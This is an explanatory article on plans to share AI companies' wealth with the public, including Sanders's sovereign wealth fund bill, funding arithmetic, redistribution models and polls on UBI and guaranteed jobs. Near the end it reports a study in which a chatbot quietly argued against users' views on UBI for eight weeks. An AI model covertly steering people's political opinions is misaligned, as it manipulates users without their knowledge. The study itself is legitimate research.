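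### Half of every large AI company

The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Each would pay a tax in newly issued shares, giving the government half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, and someone who had owned 10 percent of it would then own 5 percent. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off the AI part.

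In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, which is $350 billion on $7 trillion. Divided among about 340 million people, that is $1,030 each. Payments of that size would leave nothing for health care, education and housing, which the bill also lists as uses for the money.

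It is less clear where the cash would come from. Sanders told reporters that the fund would not sell its shares, so the money would come from company dividends. He acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. To send $350 billion a year to a fund that owned half their shares, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year, or 5 percent of the companies' total value. Large technology companies usually pay out far less than that. Congress would also have to approve the spending, as Alaska's legislature does.

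The table compares the sums if everyone in the United States had an equal share. Anthropic has not promised to divide its fund this way. Its row uses the reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

| Fund | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $75–100 billion | $220–290 | $11–15 |
| Half of every large AI company | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
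| A fund big enough to pay everyone $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | $240,000 | $12,000 |

Voluntary gifts of this size could not support anyone who had lost a job. Even Sanders's fund would have to grow nearly twelvefold to pay $1,000 a month.

Sanders also wants the fund to have control over the companies. A seven-person commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint company directors, who could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. He hopes the commission would stop decisions that cause widespread job losses. Blocking profitable layoffs would protect jobs but could reduce everyone's dividend.

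Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the bill would give the government too much control over the companies and an incentive never to let them fail. The bill forbids the fund to bail them out, but a later Congress could use other money, and would be tempted to if every voter received a cheque that depended on AI companies. The bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

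### Why the source of the money matters

An equal payment sounds as if it must reduce inequality, but that depends on who pays for it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show this with a model of how income from work, machines and AI reaches different people. In a simple version, someone with income *x* pays tax at rate *t* and receives a payment *T*, so that

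income after tax and payment = (1 − *t*)*x* + *T*

variance of those incomes = (1 − *t*)² × variance of *x*

Variance measures how spread out incomes are. The payment *T* is missing from the second line because adding the same sum to every income doesn't change the gaps between them, so only the tax reduces the variance.

If a cleaner who earns $20,000, a teacher who earns $50,000, and an investor who receives $140,000 from shares each get $10,000 a year, the total cost is $30,000 a year.

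| Who pays | Cleaner | Teacher | Investor | Gap between cleaner and investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $20,000 | $50,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 |
| Someone outside the group | $30,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| Tax on wages (43%) | $21,429 | $38,571 | $150,000 | $128,571 |
| Tax on all income (14%) | $27,143 | $52,857 | $130,000 | $102,857 |
| Tax on investment income (21%) | $30,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 |

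All three receive the same cheque, but if a tax on wages funds it, the teacher loses more than $11,000 and the investor gains $10,000. A tax on investment income would instead make the investor pay for everyone's cheque.

The second row understates what a payment does by itself. The gap stays at $120,000, but the investor's income goes from seven times the cleaner's to five times. Growiec and colleagues mention in a footnote that other measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, would change slightly. In this example it falls from 0.38 to 0.33, so a large payment can noticeably reduce it.

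The best way to fund these payments may also change over time. Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI could do all essential work, nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. Taxes on wages would then raise little. Taxes on AI services would also raise little, because software would be plentiful and the hardware to run it would be scarce. They favour either a UBI that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with that income, or universal basic capital, which gives each person a stake in companies but does not let them sell it.

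A stake would grow automatically with the economy, whereas a fixed payment would matter less each year unless Congress kept raising it. Growiec and colleagues speculate that a tax would give owners more reason to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Their model does not include how people or companies would respond to any of these policies, so it is more useful for ranking them than for predicting how much each would reduce inequality.

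### Grounds for sharing

Supporters of universal payments usually give one of three reasons why the public has a claim on AI's profits. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public participation in decisions about AI, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose one. Forty-six percent chose the argument that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 percent compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent payment for the personal data that companies used without consent to train AI.

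The shared knowledge argument resembles the Alaskan belief that the oil belongs to residents. If AI models were trained on books, songs and code that people produced over centuries, then no living person has an obviously better claim than another, and equal shares follow naturally. But novelists and engineers also depend on what earlier generations knew, and few people think that novelists or engineers owe the public half of what they earn. AI companies might be a special case because they copied so much and could make so much money from it.

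If humanity's knowledge created the wealth, a farmer in Kenya has the same claim to it as an office worker in Ohio, but Sanders's bill would pay only people in the United States. Public spending on research and infrastructure is a better argument for a national dividend, because a country's taxpayers paid for those things. Byrne's plan fits that argument best, since it ties the public's stake to what the public provided.

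Compensation for lost jobs is a strong reason to help someone like A, who lost a $90,000 job, but a weak reason to send the same cheque to C, who is still employed. It could justify universal payments if AI reduced wages or opportunities so widely that nobody could tell who had lost out. Paying people for their data would also lead to unequal shares, because a programmer who published code for 20 years contributed more than someone who never posted anything online. Sanders's bill combines this argument with the claim that AI is a product of collective intelligence. Its findings accuse a few "oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" people's creative work, and if they did, the people whose work was taken are owed more than everyone else.

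Regional results differed from the overall one. In Europe, compensation for lost jobs beat shared knowledge by 41 percent to 39, and in the Middle East and North Africa half of respondents chose it. These figures are rough because the survey covered 1,041 people in 64 countries, an average of 16 per country. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They were more urban and more comfortable with technology than the general population, and 67 percent were under 35. The organisation warns that the survey is not nationally representative.

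### Objections to taking a share

TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* summarises the case against Sanders's bill as an objection to a forced transfer of private property. The bill calls the transfer a tax, but shareholders would probably ask the courts to treat it as a seizure that requires compensation. A small investor with $20,000 of AI shares in a retirement account could lose about $10,000, and would need roughly ten years of payments to recover it. Stakes that companies give away or trade for a grid connection avoid the objection because they are voluntary, which may also be why they are so much smaller.

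Critics also expect the bill to reduce investment. A one-time tax on existing shares would do limited harm if investors believed it would never be repeated, but Sanders's bill would also apply to shares that companies issue later. If an AI company raised $1 billion by selling new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free, so the fund would get half of any value the $1 billion created. The company's private owners would gain only if the investment turned out to be worth more than $2 billion. The company could borrow instead, but lenders may be wary of a business that makes no profit. A smaller company with $190 million in AI sales would also have a strong reason to stay below $200 million.

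Universal payments also go to people who lost nothing. TNW cites a Goldman Sachs economist's estimate that about 15 million American workers could lose their jobs over a decade-long transition to AI. If all of them were out of work at once, $350 billion would give each more than $23,000 a year, compared with $1,030 if everyone received a share. The usual defence of universal payments is that AI also hurts people who keep their jobs at lower pay, and that income taxes can recover some of the money from people who did not need it.

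Another problem, raised by Fortune (2026), is that owning shares in AI companies would not necessarily make those companies pay for the disruption they cause. If AI companies competed away their profits while wages fell, as can happen in Jackson and Kanik's model, a fund that held shares only in companies that make AI models would have nothing to distribute when people needed the money most. OpenAI's idea of also buying shares in firms that use AI would reduce this risk, as would Sanders's inclusion of data centres and robot makers.

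### Jobs or income

The Collective Intelligence Project also asked people to imagine a future in which AI does most tasks. Fifty-two percent preferred a society that guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions, and 39 percent preferred one that guaranteed an income. The gap was smaller in North America, where 47 percent preferred guaranteed jobs and 41 percent preferred a guaranteed income.

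People who chose jobs talked about purpose, identity and contact with others, and some feared that idleness would lead to crime or addiction. People who chose income wanted to be free to do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Few respondents seem to have been defending their present job, since only 27 percent said it met their own definition of a good one, although 67 percent said it made a meaningful contribution to the world.

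Respondents' views on who should get the money also fit poorly with a universal payment. When a fund's budget is limited, 55 percent would rather give more to fewer people in genuine need than a little to everyone. Sixty-four percent would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. The most popular reason for sharing AI's wealth suggests equal shares, but most respondents would distribute it by need. These views are compatible if people think everyone owns the wealth and that the owners should spend it on those who need it most.

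Respondents were less consistent about cash. If AI automated many jobs in their community, 57 percent would want free public services and 10 percent would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose sending cash straight to people, and only 9 percent chose government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them, and 56 percent said they distrusted their own government. People may also think a global fund is better at sending money than at running a local hospital.

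### What American polls asked

Three American polls from 2026, often cited as evidence that the public wants a share of AI's wealth, asked about quite different things. Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 adults in June about the central idea of Sanders's bill. Just Capital, a non-profit that rates how companies treat workers and the public, reports its poll in *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. Data for Progress asked voters about four uses for a tax on AI companies.

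| Poll | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Forcing AI companies to transfer half their shares to a public fund | 69% |
| Just Capital | A direct financial benefit for everyone from the wealth AI companies generate | 65% |
| Data for Progress | A tax on AI companies to pay for retraining displaced workers | 74% |
| Data for Progress | The same tax to pay for creating jobs | 74% |
| Data for Progress | The same tax to pay for more generous unemployment insurance | 70% |
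| Data for Progress | The same tax to pay for a UBI | 59% |

The support Verasight found is surprising because "forcing" companies to hand over shares sounds harsh. But TNW points out that people tend to like redistribution in the abstract more than its details. Few respondents can have known how a forced transfer might affect their own retirement savings. Support might fall if the question mentioned such costs, as happened with student loan relief.

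Just Capital found that majorities of Democrats (75 percent), Republicans (62 percent) and independents (57 percent) favoured sharing AI's wealth. Almost every group's first choice for how to share it was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest adults leaned towards public ownership, shares, retraining and AI safety. They have the most years ahead for a stake to grow, but they may also worry more about finding work.

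### Why a UBI is less popular

The ten-point gap between Verasight's 69 percent and the 59 percent for UBI is weak evidence by itself, since different organisations asked different questions. The gap within the Data for Progress poll is more informative, because all four proposals took money from the same companies through the same kind of tax. UBI still came 15 points behind retraining. Most voters evidently did not object to the source of the money, and the difference came from how the government would spend it.

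Blue Rose Research found a similar pattern when it asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that the most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public, and among Trump voters sharing was more popular than private ownership. Yet respondents preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income. Consistent Democratic voters leaned more towards the income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the job.

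A question about sharing AI wealth is mainly about whether a few very rich companies should keep all of it, while a question about UBI is also about whether people should receive money without working. That raises the concerns about reciprocity and control that shape opinions of welfare. Retraining, by contrast, requires effort from recipients and goes to people who have lost something. Dividends and UBI also differ in size. A dividend of $1,000 a year would top up a wage, whereas people may hear "basic income" as a replacement for one. That could explain why cash was the first choice in Just Capital's poll while UBI finished last in Data for Progress's.

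Opinions about UBI can also change a lot in one conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people from three states to use an AI chatbot. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of UBI for eight weeks whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a UBI of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Others had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, which moved support 21 points in the direction it argued.

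The researchers measured the second effect immediately after the conversation, so some of it may have faded. Still, 21 points is larger than the gap between UBI and any other proposal in the Data for Progress poll. People who initially favoured UBI moved almost twice as far as those who initially opposed it, which suggests that the 59 percent could shrink quickly in a real campaign.
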